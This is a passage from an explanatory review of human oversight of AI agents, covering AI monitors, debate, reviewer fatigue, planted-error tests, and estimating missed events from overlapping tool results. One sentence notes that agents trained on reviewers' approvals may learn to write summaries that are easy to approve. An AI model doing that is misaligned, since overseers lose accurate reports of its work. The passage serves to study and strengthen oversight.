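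The overlap between two tools' results can give a rough estimate of how many events both missed. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies a similar method to document review. In the simplest version, if one tool finds 20 relevant events, another finds 25 and they share 10, the estimated total is 20 × 25/10 = 50. Together they found 35, so about 15 are still missing. But this assumes that the tools' errors are independent. If both tools find the same 20 events and miss the same 30, the estimated total is 20 × 20/20 = 20, when the true total is 50.

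### More AI assistance or less delegation

Sun and colleagues favor AI-assisted oversight because agents can do more than their users can follow, but users remain responsible for the results. In their view, an AI monitor should pick out the decisions that matter, show the evidence, and leave the judgment to the user. Kim and colleagues make a similar case, arguing that checking an agent's work now takes more effort than producing it.

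Some proposals give AI a larger role. In debate, AI systems argue for and against a claim, and a person judges their arguments instead of doing the underlying task. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the evidence for debate is mainly theoretical, and that training AI to check individual steps has worked best in subjects such as mathematics, where a step has a clear right answer.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that organizations should restructure how they delegate work to AI agents, because extended use of AI weakens the attention and skills people need to oversee it. Tired reviewers approve more readily, and if developers train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to write summaries that are easy to approve.

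Their proposals include:

- limiting what an agent can do without approval
- having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's
- rotating reviewers and having them practice the work without AI
- keeping people who benefit from an approval from giving it
- planting known errors to test whether reviewers catch them
- comparing agents' summaries with the raw logs

An organization could test its AI tools with planted errors too, by adding known events to a copy of a trace and counting how many appear in the summary.

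Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that users may dislike the extra effort. They partly agree with critics who say better tools will solve the problem, but reply that no interface can eliminate fatigue and that explanations can create unwarranted trust. The misplaced confidence that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found is consistent with that reply. The evidence that overseeing agents erodes skills over time is weaker, since much of it comes from self-reports, early studies and research on other kinds of automation. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that research on human oversight relies heavily on artificial tasks and conceptual argument.

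*READY or Not* (2026) recommends measuring how well human review works instead of assuming that it helps. It cites an analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. It also warns that mandatory review can give false assurance if reviewers cannot do the checking.

The two positions overlap, since Mitchell and colleagues also support automated checks and AI monitors. The positions differ mainly on how much to let agents do before people can check the results. In the purchasing example, the company could let its agents compare suppliers freely but require a person to approve any exemption from the rule requiring competing quotes. That person would need to read the supplier note and the purchasing policy, not the whole graph.
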